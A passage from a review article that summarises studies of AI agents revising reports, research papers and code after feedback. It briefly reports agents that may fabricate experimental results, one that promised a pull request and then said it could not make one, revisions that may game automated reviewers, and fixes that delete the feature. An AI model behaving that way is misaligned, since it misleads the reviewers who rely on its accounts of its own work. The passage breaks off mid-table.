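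The agents also undid changes they had made in response to earlier feedback. Sonar's report met 90% of the requests made so far after the first revision, but only 66% by the fourth version. That 66% includes the newest request, which agents generally met about 90% of the time. If Sonar did too, its fourth version met only about 54% of the two older requests. The earlier feedback was in the prompt throughout, so missing feedback does not explain the decline.

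Putting several requests into one message worked better. Coverage rose more as the number of requests grew, the incorporation rate stayed high, and the break rate fell. Chen and colleagues suggest that agents edit less disruptively when they have more targets. Batching would help even without that effect, because each extra revision could break parts of the report that were already right. If each revision broke a quarter of the original criteria that were still met and never restored any, about 42% (0.75³) would remain intact after three revisions, compared with 75% after one.

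### An edit plan and a separate reviser

The researchers tried two remedies on OpenAI's agent and DR Tulu. In the first, GPT-4.1 turned the feedback into a step-by-step *edit plan*, and the agent received a fixed instruction to carry out only those steps and avoid rewriting the rest. In the second, a separate model with a search tool, Qwen3-30B, revised the report instead of the research agent.

| Agent and feedback | Break rate, no remedy | Break rate, edit plan | Break rate, separate reviser |
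|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, content | 29.6% | 16.1% | 10.7% |
| DR Tulu, content | 25.6% | 14.1% | 9.5% |
| OpenAI, format | 19.1% | 14.5% | 16.8% |
| DR Tulu, format | 13.1% | 12.1% | 12.6% |

These simple changes led to much better revisions after content feedback. With the separate reviser, coverage rose by 5.1 points for OpenAI's reports and 5.8 for DR Tulu's. When the agents revised their own reports, coverage fell by 3.7 points for OpenAI's and rose by only 0.6 for DR Tulu's. The separate reviser, Qwen3-30B, is a fairly small model, so the results suggest that much of the damage comes from how research agents revise, and that careful editing doesn't require a very powerful model.

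Neither remedy helped much with format requests, and citations remained a problem. After content feedback, the citation faithfulness of OpenAI's reports fell by 22.2 points with no remedy, 26.3 with an edit plan and 30.4 with the separate reviser. DR Tulu's rose by 1.3 points with an edit plan but fell by 8.4 with the separate reviser. A developer who chose the separate reviser for its coverage scores could end up with more complete reports whose sources support fewer of their claims.

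### Feedback on the research instead of the report

The requests in Mr Dre tell the agent what to add. A reviewer could instead tell the agent that it relied on press coverage where the argument needed official documents, and leave it to find them. Sabharwal, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of advice in *Multi-Turn Evaluation of Deep Research Agents Under Process-Level Feedback*, using 50 tasks from DRACO, a set of complex research questions in ten fields, including finance, law and medicine.

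After a judge had graded a report, GPT-4.1 looked for patterns in the criteria the report had met and failed. For example, a report that covered a broad topic but missed specific points within it had probably not gone deep enough. GPT-4.1 then wrote advice on two or three themes, saying where to dig further and what kinds of evidence to look for. It was instructed not to restate the criteria. Three models running in LangChain's Open Deep Research revised their reports twice using this kind of advice. In a separate run, they revised once with no guidance. The scores are out of 100.

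| Model | First report | One self-revision | One round of advice | Two rounds of advice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 37.8 | 40.2 | 53.1 | 54.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | 44.8 | 44.9 | 56.2 | 51.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 57.2 | 56.7 | 65.4 | 69.4 |

In Sabharwal and colleagues' study, one round of advice raised scores by 8 to 15 points, a much better result than in Mr Dre. The revised reports met 35% to 40% of all the criteria that the first reports had failed, including many that the advice did not address. Mr Dre's 90% is not directly comparable because it covers only the criterion in the request.

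In one task, on methods for detecting deepfakes, the agent was told that its report treated the technology and the law too superficially. The revised version named the relevant article of the EU's AI Act and gave figures for how much worse detectors perform outside the laboratory. Its score rose from 50 to 79, although it lost a statistic about harm to women. In a financial task about the exchange operator CME Group, the agent was advised to use quarterly filings. It found some of the figures but not the cash flow for the first quarter of 2025, on which several calculations depended. It also replaced a correct income figure with a wrong one and left a $500 million debt out of its table. The score fell from 14.0 to 10.1. Good advice helps little if the agent can't find the evidence, and the agent may still damage other parts of the report while trying to follow it.

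The first revision broke between 13% and 17% of previously met criteria. GPT-4.1-mini's rate was 14.5%, compared with 38.6% for the LangChain agent in Mr Dre, which ran mostly on the same model. The tasks, judges and scoring all differed, and Mr Dre counted partial losses. But after self-revision, the agent's break rate was lower in Mr Dre (8.5%) than in the DRACO study (12.9%), so stricter scoring probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The kind of request may matter. The LangChain agent plans a new research project for every revision, and a request about one missing point could make the whole project focus on that point. Advice on several themes would keep the plan broader. This explanation would also fit the finding that several requests at once do less damage than one.

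### Why a second round helped less

The two GPT models improved little or got worse in the second round. The table shows how many criteria each model gained and lost in total, and how much of the second version remained in the third. "Text kept" is the share of five-word sequences from the second version that reappeared in the third.

| Model | First round: gained / lost | Second round: gained / lost | Citations kept | Text kept |
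|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | 393 / 126 | 237 / 211 | 37% | 7% |
| GPT-4.1 | 374 / 166 | 219 / 281 | 27% | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 301 / 166 | 197 / 123 | 54% | 27% |

When GPT-4.1 revised a report, it kept 2% of the wording and about a quarter of the citations. It was in effect writing a new report on the same subject, so it had to get everything right again that the old version had got right. The break rate in the second round was 24% for GPT-4.1, 19% for GPT-4.1-mini and 9% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash, which kept the most of its earlier version.

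Three models are too few to prove that keeping text prevents breaks, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash was the strongest of the three to begin with. It also did much more work, using 4 million input tokens per report in the second round. But some direct evidence suggests that rewriting alone does damage. None of the advice was about presentation, yet in the first round GPT-4.1 gained 24 presentation criteria and lost 23, as we would expect if each new version varied partly by chance.

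Self-revision produced similar gains and losses. After revising, DeepSeek-V4-Flash met 199 criteria it had previously missed, but no longer met 198 it had previously met. Its score hardly changed, so someone who saw only the score might have thought the model had not changed the report.

The second round mostly helped weak reports. For GPT-4.1, the reports that improved had averaged 45 points beforehand, and those that got worse had averaged 66. Sabharwal and colleagues attribute this to weaker reports having more room to improve. Chance probably contributes too, because a report that scored well partly through luck will tend to score lower when the agent rewrites it. Either way, it makes sense to keep the earlier version in case the new one is worse.

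Rewriting from memory or a summary should make it even harder to keep what was already right. When Yen and colleagues replaced the earlier attempts in the prompt with a summary, success rates hardly changed on programming tasks but fell by 7.2 points on research reports from ResearchRubrics and by 14.4 points on medical questions.

### Do stronger models preserve more?

Most of the agents in these two studies ran on small or older models. Chen and colleagues also tested the stronger o3 version of OpenAI's agent, at an estimated $5 to $8 per report, but on only ten questions. After content feedback, it broke 19.1% of criteria and its coverage fell by 11.3 points. Ten questions are too few to tell whether o3 is better than o4-mini, but these results make it unlikely that the problem disappears with o3.

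Better evidence on stronger models comes from ordinary editing. In *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate*, Laban, Schnabel and Neville (2026) gave 19 models reversible editing instructions. In one task, the model splits an organisation's accounts into separate files by type of expense, then in a new session merges them back in date order. A perfect editor would restore the original document, so any difference is damage. The researchers ran ten such round trips in a row on documents from 52 fields.

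| Model | Similarity to the original after 2 edits | After 10 | After 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 86.6% | 80.9% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 79.5% | 73.1% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 79.4% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4.1 | 88.9% | 62.2% | 49.5% |

Stronger models did less damage, but even the best three lost about a quarter of the content on average. If every edit did the same proportion of damage, these three would lose between 1% and 1.7% per edit, which is easy to miss in one revision but serious after twenty. Python code was the exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving it almost perfectly. The edits reorganised whole documents and gave the models no critique to interpret. Correcting one figure should be safer.

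*Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, by Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026; a different team from the one behind *Feedback Friction*), reports a more favourable result. Models revised short texts up to eight times to satisfy several mechanical rules at once, such as an exact word count and a list of words to include. After each attempt, a program reported every rule the text still broke. GPT-5.6 Sol's final text met all the rules in 99.8% of cases, and Claude Opus 5's did in 99.0%. For twelve smaller models that the researchers ran themselves, the rate ranged from 17% to 76%.

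The best models can therefore fix one thing without permanently losing another, at least in a short text. But they also got far more complete feedback than the agents in Mr Dre. If a revision broke a rule, the program's next report listed the violation, and the model could fix it. An agent in Mr Dre got feedback on one missing criterion at a time, which usually didn't mention what the agent had just broken. A reviewer that checks only for the requested changes likewise won't tell the reviser what else the revision broke.

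### Editing in place

A reviser has to make every change a correction requires and leave everything else alone. Simply changing less is therefore not quite the right goal, even if rewriting causes much of the damage. *The Last Mile Is the File* (2026) gives the example of a wrong electricity total in a spreadsheet that also appears in a chart and in the conclusions of a presentation. Correcting only the spreadsheet is *under-editing*, while correcting all three but also altering the raw records is *over-editing*.

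Models tend to over-edit. *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) asked models to improve the same passages of abstracts that human writers had edited. The models made wider changes than the people did, even when told to stay within a word, a phrase or a sentence. These restricted edits also improved the worst abstracts less than unrestricted ones did. Models also over-edit code, though *When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) found that explicitly telling them to preserve the original helps.

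A developer can also prevent the model from rewriting the whole document. *APRES* (2026), a system that revises scientific papers, has the model specify passages to find and their replacements, because models asked for the whole paper tended to shorten it drastically. *PatchWrite* (2026) limits each edit to a marked stretch of the manuscript, checks that the document still compiles and that its evidence is in order, and restores the previous version if either check fails. In tests on 24 short manuscripts with eight kinds of planted fault, it preserved the surrounding material every time. Those tests used prepared edits, so they show that the safeguard works but provide little evidence of how well a model would choose the edits.

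Giving a model editing tools is not enough to make it keep what was already right. Laban and colleagues let four models read and write files and run code. After 20 edits, the models scored an average of 6 points lower with these tools than when they typed out the new document directly. They mostly used the tools to write out whole files again.

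## Can agents revise research papers in response to peer review?

Peer reviewers of a scientific paper often ask for more than edits to the text. They may want a comparison with a stronger method, a test on more realistic data, or evidence that the central idea is new. An agent then has to work out the concern behind the comment, perhaps write code and run an experiment, and revise the paper to fit the result. Sometimes the reviewer is mistaken, and the agent should explain why.

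### What GPT-4 did with reviewers' comments

*ARIES* (D'Arcy, Ross and colleagues, 2023), an early study of this task, linked real review comments to the edits that authors made in response. The computer science papers it used came from OpenReview, a website that publishes conference reviews and successive versions of papers. The researchers labelled 196 comments by hand, and a program matched about 3,900 more.

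Researchers addressed 78% of the hand-labelled comments on their papers, but for 28% of the comments they only replied to the reviewer. About half of the comments therefore led to a change in the paper. An agent that edits the paper after every comment would follow reviewers more closely than these researchers did, which isn't necessarily an improvement.

D'Arcy and colleagues then gave GPT-4 the original papers and 85 of the comments. GPT-4 could not run experiments, so the researchers told it to use placeholders or invented details for any missing information. Two of them compared its edits with the authors' own.

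| Feature of the edit | GPT-4 | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| Does exactly what the reviewer asked | 94% | 68% |
| Reuses the wording of the comment | 48% | 4% |
| Promises to deal with the point later or elsewhere | 21% | 6% |
| Contains specific technical details | 38% | 53% |

GPT-4 tended to follow the wording of a comment more than its purpose. When one reviewer wanted a method tested on more natural disturbances, such as noisy or blurred input, GPT-4 added a sentence stating that the authors had also investigated these. Human authors were more willing to disagree. When a reviewer questioned the use of 80% of the data for training, the authors added that this was a standard split.

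About half of the comments could be answered from the paper and general knowledge. For these, the judges found GPT-4's edit more thorough than the authors' in 31% of cases and less thorough in 19%. For comments that needed new information, they found GPT-4's edit more thorough in 19% of cases and less thorough in 40%. The judges knew which edits came from GPT-4, and they did not assess whether the edits were correct.

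Some of these habits persisted after GPT-4. *XtraGPT* (2025), which introduced a model trained to revise papers, found that language models often made superficial edits that missed the point of an instruction, wrote needlessly long passages and overused words such as "comprehensive".

### Agents compared with the papers' own authors

Newer agents can run the missing experiments themselves. In *Can AI Revise Research Papers with Human Review Feedback?*, Luo, Huang and colleagues (2026) introduced ReviseBench, a benchmark that tests how well agents understand a paper, carry out experiments and write up the revision. The agent works from a fixed set of human criticisms and may edit the paper's code, run experiments and rewrite the manuscript, but it gets no second review. Vats, Sharma and colleagues (2026) set out to remove that limit in *AppliedScientist*.

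ReviseBench makes pairwise comparisons between an agent's revision and the authors' *camera-ready version*, the final text they prepared for publication. An agent that revises as well as the authors should win about half of these comparisons. The best models Luo and colleagues tested won less than 10%.

This is a demanding standard because the authors knew their own code and data, and their work had passed review, since only accepted papers have a camera-ready version. The study appeared in July 2026, and the strongest current models are newer than those it tested. Still, the win rate was so low that newer models would have to do much better to match the authors.

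Luo and colleagues name three recurring faults: incremental revision, unprofessional revision and potential data fabrication. Fabrication is the most serious for a review loop. An agent asked to run an experiment can invent plausible results instead, and a reviewer who reads only the manuscript may not be able to tell.

### Five rounds of review

AppliedScientist gives the agent more chances. Vats and colleagues selected 30 papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR), a leading machine-learning conference. ICLR had rejected 25 and narrowly accepted five. All had public code and experiments that could run on a single graphics card.

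An agent called the scientist revised each paper five times. It could search the literature, change the code, run new experiments and rewrite the manuscript, and it kept all its earlier drafts, results and reviews. After each revision, an AI reviewer read the new manuscript and reviewed it with no memory of earlier versions, so that its previous scores could not influence the next one. One paper took about nine hours and cost about $65.

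The researchers compared three sources of guidance:

| Condition | Guidance for the first revision | Guidance for the next four |
|---|---|---|
| Human-initialised | The conference's written reviews | A new AI review each time |
| AI-initialised | An AI review of the original paper | A new AI review each time |
| Self-revision | A fixed instruction to criticise its own draft | The same fixed instruction |

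Papers revised using human or AI reviews improved much more than self-revised papers, and the two reviewed groups ended with nearly the same score. This suggests that the AI reviews were about as useful for guiding revision as the human ones. These results also support ordinary critique more strongly than the experiments by Yen and colleagues, in which critiques from a model without the marking scheme gave almost no benefit beyond trying again.

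However, the same reviewer guided and graded the revisions, and the scientist could see the score its previous version had received. Some of the advantage over self-revision may therefore come from learning what this reviewer rewards. As a check, Vats and colleagues had an outside tool, Stanford Reviewer, score the human-initialised revisions without showing its reviews to the scientist. They did not use it on the other two conditions, so its scores can't confirm the advantage over self-revision.

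### How much comes from picking the best version?

In the human-initialised condition, the average score from the system's own reviewer rose from 5.37 to 6.53, and the outside reviewer's average rose from 5.50 to 6.15. Both final averages use each paper's best revision, which is not necessarily its last.

This matters because the scores moved around a lot. One paper on time series started at 7 and then scored 5, 5, 7, 4 and 7. Some of these swings may be real, since a revision can damage a paper, but some are probably noise in the reviewer's judgment. Vats and colleagues publish the full sequence of scores for ten papers, which gives these averages:

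| Version | Average score from the system's own reviewer |
|---|---|
| Original | 5.3 |
| Revision 1 | 5.0 |
| Revision 2 | 5.1 |
| Revision 3 | 5.8 |
| Revision 4 | 5.7 |
| Revision 5 | 5.8 |
| Best revision of each paper | 6.6 |

Scores rose by 1.3 points from the original to the best revision, but by only 0.5 from the original to the last revision. The last revision scored higher than the original for five papers, the same for four and lower for one. With ten papers, a gain of 0.5 could easily be due to chance, although Vats and colleagues report that scores rose steadily across all 30.

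Picking the best score could by itself explain the gain reported for the system's own reviewer, from 5.37 to 6.53. If revision did nothing and each review added random noise with a standard deviation of one point, the best of five scores would average about 1.16 points above the paper's true level, which matches the reported gain. The variation in the ten papers was similar, with a paper's five revision scores having a standard deviation of about 1.1 points around their own average. The rise is therefore weak evidence of improvement on its own.

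The 0.65-point rise in the outside reviewer's scores is more convincing, but it is inflated too if the researchers chose the revision that the outside reviewer scored highest. Choosing by their own reviewer's scores would avoid favouring lucky scores from the outside reviewer. The paper describes the procedure only as the same "best-revision aggregation". In the ten detailed cases, the outside score rose for seven papers, fell for two and stayed the same for one. The outside reviewer also generally gave later revisions higher scores, which is better evidence than the best-version figure.

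Neither score shows that the conference would now accept the papers. The system's own AI reviewer gave all 30 papers at least a 6 at their best revision, compared with 12 papers before revision. But it gave the original versions of the ten papers an average of 5.3, while the conference's human reviewers gave them 3.9. That difference is larger than the whole reported gain. No human reviewers scored the revised versions.

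In a separate test, the AI reviewer's scores correlated at 0.57 with average human ratings, and its accept-or-reject decisions matched the conference's 76.2% of the time. That is reasonable evidence that it can tell stronger papers from weaker ones. The test did not cover whether it can tell if one version of a paper is better than the last, which is a finer judgment.

### What does "resolved" mean?

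The scores give little information about individual criticisms, so Vats and colleagues also counted weaknesses. An *execution weakness* is a problem with how the authors carried out or presented the work, such as a missing comparison, weak evidence or unclear writing. An *idea weakness* is a lack of novelty or significance in the contribution. AppliedScientist resolved 128 of 150 execution weaknesses (85.3%) and 2 of 18 idea weaknesses (11.1%).

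The paper does not explain how the researchers decided whether a weakness was resolved. They may have compared the manuscripts, relied on the scientist's own record of what it had addressed, or checked whether later reviews still raised the point. The discussion of objections that the reviewer "retains" until the final round suggests that they checked later reviews.

If so, some weaknesses may have counted as resolved because the reviewer failed to mention them again. It had no list of earlier criticisms to check. Let *r* be the share of weaknesses that the agent really repaired, and *m* the chance that a fresh review mentions a weakness that is still there. Then:

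apparent resolution rate = 1 − (1 − *r*) × *m*

The table shows what the reported 85.3% would mean for different values of *m*.

| Chance that a new review repeats an unrepaired criticism | True repair rate |
|---|---|
| 100% | 85% |
| 75% | 80% |
| 50% | 71% |
| 25% | 41% |

The same formula gives a minimum value of *m* for idea weaknesses. Only 11.1% of them disappeared, so the reviewer must have repeated at least 89% of those that remained. If it was equally consistent about execution weaknesses, their true repair rate would be about 84%, and the problem would be minor.

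The reviewer may not have been equally consistent across different kinds of criticism. Its instructions require a literature search and an assessment of novelty in every review, so it will probably raise a novelty objection each time. It may be less likely to mention a particular missing experiment each time, because it could focus on any of the paper's other flaws instead. Vats and colleagues could measure this by having the reviewer assess the same unrevised paper twice and counting how many criticisms from the first review are absent from the second.

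The totals are also hard to reconcile with the detailed results. With 2 of 18 idea weaknesses resolved, 16 should remain, but the researchers found 17 idea objections in the final reviews. The extra objection may have appeared in a later round. The ten papers described in detail, supposedly chosen at random, contain half of the execution weaknesses and 13 of the 18 idea weaknesses. Ten papers chosen at random from 30 would be very unlikely to contain so many, so the totals may cover fewer than 30 papers.

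Comparing the manuscripts directly would avoid the memory problem, but models are not very good at this either. In *AutoSupervision*, Li, Jung and colleagues (2026) gave models a reviewer's concern, the authors' reply and the revised paper, using peer-review records from the journal *Nature Communications*. The models had to decide whether the concern was resolved, how much the paper had changed, and which passages proved it. The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, scored 0.501 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines these three tasks. Part of the score depends on finding the same passages as the reference answer, so 0.501 doesn't mean the model was wrong half the time. GPT-5.5 produced the reference answers after also seeing the reviewers' later comments, but its answers may still contain errors.

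GPT-5.5 did much worse without the revised paper. It scored 0.455 with all the material, 0.394 without the authors' reply and 0.236 without the paper, so the authors' statements that they had fixed a problem were a poor substitute for the revised text.

Even an imperfect check may help. In a small test on ten papers, Li and colleagues had GPT-5.5 revise each paper twice, with or without a check between the two revisions. When DeepSeek-V4-Flash checked the first revision, the second improved 29.2% of the concerns and made none worse, as rated by a judge model. Without a check, it made substantially more of them worse.

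Another option is to build the tracking of criticisms into the system. *PaperJury* (Wang, An and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that tracks each issue from one round to the next. The system can also reject an invalid criticism or leave a decision to the authors, so a criticism does not have to lead to an edit.

### Why weaknesses in the idea remain

The low success rate on idea weaknesses is partly a result of the instructions. Vats and colleagues told the scientist agent to keep the paper's central contribution fixed, and to record a concern as unresolved if it could only be resolved by replacing that contribution. This was a sensible way to keep the agent from turning the paper into a different project, but it means that the success rate of 2 out of 18 does not measure how well the agent could improve a weak idea if it were free to change it.

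The rate is also imprecise because it is based on only 18 cases, with a 95% confidence interval of about 3% to 33%. Its difference from the execution rate is still much too large to be due to chance.

Most of the remaining objections had a real basis. Vats and colleagues checked the 14 that cited specific earlier work and found that all 23 cited papers existed, were relevant and supported the objections. But in two cases the cited work was a previous online version of the paper under review. The researchers counted these objections as valid, although most authors would regard them as false alarms and no revision could have answered them.

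An agent can improve a paper without changing its central idea, as the published review of one revised paper shows. The original paper described an attack on image-processing models that uses a hidden trigger in the input. According to the review, the revised version corrected a measurement that had mixed up the effect of the attack with the effect of the trigger covering part of the image. It also proposed an explanation of how the attack works and a method for detecting it. The reviewer called the correction the strongest part of the paper but noted that the attack itself was prior work and that the perfect detection results came from only 15 test cases. The reviewer gave the paper 6 out of 10 and recommended acceptance.

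*ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026) describes a system with a different task, since it writes new papers instead of revising existing ones and can change its idea. A reviewer agent scores the draft, and another agent runs experiments to answer the criticisms. This repeats until the score is high enough or the system reaches a maximum number of rounds. A separate agent then judges whether the paper meets a conference's standard and can send the project back for changes to the idea if it doesn't.

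ScientistTwo outperformed the published human method on 86 of 107 research problems. Its papers also received higher scores from Stanford Reviewer than the average accepted paper at two leading conferences. These results suggest that agents can produce good ideas when they are free to choose them, but Nam and colleagues did not measure how many weaknesses in the ideas the reviews helped fix. Stopping as soon as a score is good enough also favours papers that received lucky reviews, for the same reason that picking the best of five versions does.

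### Fixing most weaknesses but losing to the authors

Revisions by agents resolved 85% of execution weaknesses in one study and lost more than 90% of comparisons with human authors in another. These results can both be true mainly because the two studies compare the revisions with different things. *APRES*, the system that revises only a paper's presentation, uses a third basis of comparison.

| Study | What the revision is compared with | Who judges | Result |
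|---|---|---|---|
| *APRES* | The original paper | Human experts | Experts prefer the revision 79% of the time |
| AppliedScientist | The original paper | Two AI reviewers | Best revision scores 1.16 and 0.65 points higher |
| ReviseBench | The authors' own final version | Pairwise comparison | Revision wins less than 10% of the time |

Suppose a paper deserves a score of 5, an agent's revision deserves a 6, and the authors' own revision deserves a 7. The agent has improved the paper, but its revision would still lose every direct comparison with the authors' version.

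The 79% for *APRES* also shows how much presentation alone can affect experts' preferences. The researchers first searched for review criteria that predicted a paper's citations a year later. A model then rewrote papers to score better on those criteria, with instructions not to alter the experimental results. Experts usually preferred the rewritten papers, although they contained no new evidence. A better score from an automated reviewer is harder to interpret. *The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) points out that if the science stays the same, a higher score could reflect clearer writing or manipulation of the reviewer.

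The criticisms in AppliedScientist were also easier to act on than many real ones. The 85% refers to weaknesses raised by the AI reviewer, which was told to suggest specific, practical changes and avoid experiments too large to run. It also helped that all the experiments in the chosen papers fitted on one graphics card. Human reviewers often ask for things that are much harder to provide. Agents in ReviseBench had to address human criticisms, and had one attempt instead of five.

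A single serious flaw can get a paper rejected, but counting resolved weaknesses gives each one equal weight. In the ten detailed cases from AppliedScientist, two papers had all their execution weaknesses resolved, but none had all its execution and idea weaknesses resolved. Vats and colleagues used a model to classify the reasons for rejection in 500 other papers. Execution alone accounted for 48% of rejections, ideas alone for 35%, and both together for 17%. If an agent fixed every execution weakness but no idea weaknesses, about half of those papers would still have a reason for rejection.

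Agents may also fail to recognise which criticism matters most. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two case studies in which agents wrote papers and received reviews from several AI tools. Human experts rejected both papers. The AI reviews mentioned some of the flaws that the experts considered most damaging, such as hand-picked and synthetic examples, but listed them among many minor concerns. The agents gave all the criticisms similar weight. They also paid too much attention to one lenient review that accepted the paper.

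Weak ideas probably explain less of the poor result in ReviseBench. Its papers had all been accepted, so their reviewers must have found the ideas at least good enough. The agents more likely lost on the quality of their experiments and writing, the kind of work AppliedScientist appears to do well.

Fabrication could account for part of that contrast. AppliedScientist's reviewer sees only the manuscript and is instructed not to audit the code. If the scientist had invented the results of a requested experiment, the reviewer could easily have treated the weakness as resolved. There is no evidence that this happened, but Vats and colleagues report no independent check of the new results.

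A direct test would be fairly simple to set up, because authors often revise rejected papers and publish them elsewhere. Human experts could compare those published versions with AppliedScientist's final revisions, without knowing which was which, and rerun the new experiments in both.

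## Do coding agents fix what reviewers report, and how can a fix be verified?

It is often a matter of judgment whether a revised paper has answered its reviewers, but a code reviewer can sometimes check a fix with a test that fails while the defect is there and passes once it is gone. Studies of real software projects rarely use such tests. Most record whether people accepted the code or closed the discussion, which is easier to measure but doesn't show whether the agent fixed what the reviewer reported.

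Programmers usually propose changes to a shared project through a *pull request*, a set of edits that the project's maintainers can merge into the code or close without merging. Reviewers can attach a *review comment* to particular lines, and the replies to it form a thread. Someone who considers the matter settled can mark the thread as *resolved*. GitHub, a website that hosts software projects, also labels a comment *outdated* when the lines it refers to change, and neither label requires anyone to run the code.

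AI systems now sometimes both write code and review it. In *AI-to-AI Code Reviews of GitHub Pull Requests*, Selvanayagam and Ghaleb (2026) identified 2.83 million pull requests written by agents between January 2024 and April 2026. An AI reviewed at least 248,641 of them (8.8%), usually the same product that had written the code.

### What merge rates leave out

In *When AI Teammates Meet Code Review*, Nachuma and Zibran (2026) examined 33,596 agent-written pull requests in popular projects. Maintainers merged 71.5% of them and closed 21.6% without merging, while the other 6.9% were still open. The merge rate ranged from 43.0% for GitHub's Copilot to 82.6% for OpenAI's Codex.

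These rates are weak evidence of how agents respond to criticism, because most successful pull requests receive none. *Are We All Using Agents the Same Way?* (2026) found review comments on only 1,501 of 6,819 accepted pull requests. Peralta, Hoshi and colleagues (2026), in *Why Are Agentic Pull Requests Merged or Rejected?*, read 364 merged ones by hand. In 288, they saw no sign that a reviewer had asked for changes or made any. In 28, the agent revised its code after feedback and nobody else edited it. In another 28, a reviewer changed the code before the merge. In one of these, the reviewer corrected Copilot's work and merged it without asking for another attempt, so anyone judging agents by merges would credit Copilot with a repair that a person made.

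Rejections are just as ambiguous. *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (Ehsani, Al Mujahid and colleagues, 2026) classified 562 rejected pull requests by their main reason for failure. No person had meaningfully engaged with 228 of them, 142 duplicated other work, and 99 failed automated builds or tests. Only nine failed mainly because the agent did not follow a reviewer's instructions. As with the survey by Cemri and colleagues, this small number does not mean that agents usually act on critiques. Most of these pull requests never received instructions from a reviewer, and a failed attempt to comply could be classified as "incomplete implementation" instead.

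Agents seem to abandon few reviews outright. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) reports a "ghosting" rate of 3.8% among rejected pull requests that had received human feedback. But an agent that replies may still not fix the problem. *Why Are AI Agent Involved Pull Requests (Fix-Related) Remain Unmerged?* (2026) found that maintainers closed 26.1% of 8,106 pull requests intended as fixes without merging them. The fix was wrong or incomplete in 15.3% of those closed.

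Nachuma and Zibran read 60 pull requests closely and found 32 in which reviewers gave concrete feedback and the agent made targeted revisions. Maintainers merged 30 of the 32, but this is not a success rate for acting on feedback. The researchers labelled each pull request with the main reason for its outcome, and the other labels were reasons for failure, such as "incomplete solution". A review loop that went badly would probably have received one of those labels and been left out of the 32.

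In their larger sample, a pull request that received at least one review was much more likely to be merged, while making more commits (saved sets of changes) had no clear effect of its own. The reviews may have improved the code, but reviewers may also have chosen the most promising work. Rahman, Alam and colleagues (2026) surveyed 239 practitioners for *Who Pays the Review Cost?* and found that their willingness to review AI-written code depended on whether the change was limited in scope, had evidence beyond automated checks and came from a responsive contributor.

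The same problem affects comparisons between human and AI reviewers. Chowdhury, Banik and colleagues (2026) found in *From Industry Claims to Empirical Reality* that maintainers merged 68.4% of agents' pull requests and closed 21.6% without merging when all the reviewers were human. When all the reviewers were AI, maintainers merged 45.2% and closed 34.9% without merging. The AI reviews may have been less useful, but people are also unlikely to merge a pull request that none of them has looked at, whatever the AI wrote about it.

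### What happened to individual comments

*Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (Zhong, Noei and colleagues, 2026) examined 278,790 conversations attached to specific code in 300 projects. It counted a conversation as leading to a *related change* if a later edit addressed a comment and remained when maintainers merged the pull request. A language model judged whether edits addressed comments written in ordinary language, and its judgments matched the researchers' in all 50 cases they checked.

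People exchanged 11.8% more comments when reviewing agents' code than when reviewing other people's code. In one 16-turn conversation, a reviewer asked an agent to move some changes to a separate pull request. The agent promised to create one, but when the reviewer asked where it was, the agent said it could not create pull requests.

Zhong and colleagues also report that 47.6% of conversations about human-written code ended in a related change without further exchanges with an AI, compared with 17.5% for agents' code. The two figures cover different parts of the conversation, so the gap doesn't establish that agents ignore comments more often than people do. A human author's replies belong to the same stage as the reviewer's comments, so 99.8% of conversations about human-written code end at that stage. An agent's reply ends the stage, and agents replied in about two thirds of conversations.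 The 17.5% excludes any changes that followed those replies.

Of the 33.6% of conversations about agents' code that ended before a reply, about half led to a related change (17.5 ÷ 33.6 ≈ 52%). That is close to the figure for human authors, although these conversations may not be typical. A related change also counts only if the pull request is merged. If an agent fixes exactly what the reviewer reported but the maintainers close the pull request for another reason, the conversation is counted as having no related change.

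### Testing the code after a review

An experiment can avoid some of these problems by running the revised code. *SWE-Review* (2026) scores AI reviewers by the share of software problems resolved in a loop where an agent writes code, the reviewer criticises it and the agent revises it. This is a much better test of a reviewer's usefulness than whether its comments sound convincing. However, Alenezi (2026) notes in *AI Code Review Requires Revision-Aware Evidence of Concern Resolution* that SWE-Review assesses the loop as a whole and not each concern. A loop could end in working code even if the agent ignored some valid comments.

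Zhang, Ruan and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing individual comments in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*. They collected human comments on real pull requests and had GPT-5.2 turn each suitable comment into a test. Each test had to fail on the code the reviewer criticised and pass on the later version that addressed the comment. A coding agent, Claude Code running Sonnet 4.6, then received each comment without its test and tried to revise the code. Its revisions passed the tests for 234 of 481 comments (49%).

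Zhang and colleagues used this step only to find comments that the agent could act on, and they discarded the other 247. The 49% is still a rough estimate of how often one agent's revision satisfied a real reviewer's request. The true repair rate may be higher, because some tests accept only one solution. Of the 234 tests they kept, 192 inspect the text or structure of the code, and only 42 run it. In one case, a reviewer wanted a database field that could hold longer text, and the test looked for the field type the reviewer had named, so an agent that solved the problem another way would have failed.

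The researchers then replaced the human comments with reviews from four AI tools. The share of tests the same agent passed ranged from 20.1% with reviews from Codex to 32.1% with reviews from Claude Code. Human reviews score 100% on this benchmark, but only because the researchers had discarded every human comment that did not lead to a pass. The AI tools' low scores partly reflect a difference in what human and AI reviewers noticed, since the AI reviews also raised valid issues that the tests did not cover. Two annotators judged 77 of 92 sampled AI comments useful.

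### Removing the defect by removing the feature

A bad revision can also pass a test that checks only whether the defect is gone. Wynter (2026), in *Fixed or Deleted?*, planted 31 defects in 25 pull requests for ten open-source projects. Many broke project rules that an agent could not easily infer from the code, such as a requirement that every new command come with a test. Three Claude models of different sizes either reviewed and repaired the code on their own or received findings from an automated checker. Each finding gave the location of a defect and the goal of the repair, but not the correction itself.

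Wynter counted a run as a repair only if all its defects were gone, the code compiled and the new feature was still there. The last column shows the results when the checker no longer warned agents that they had deleted one of the feature's files.

| Model | Alone | With findings | With findings but no deletion warning |
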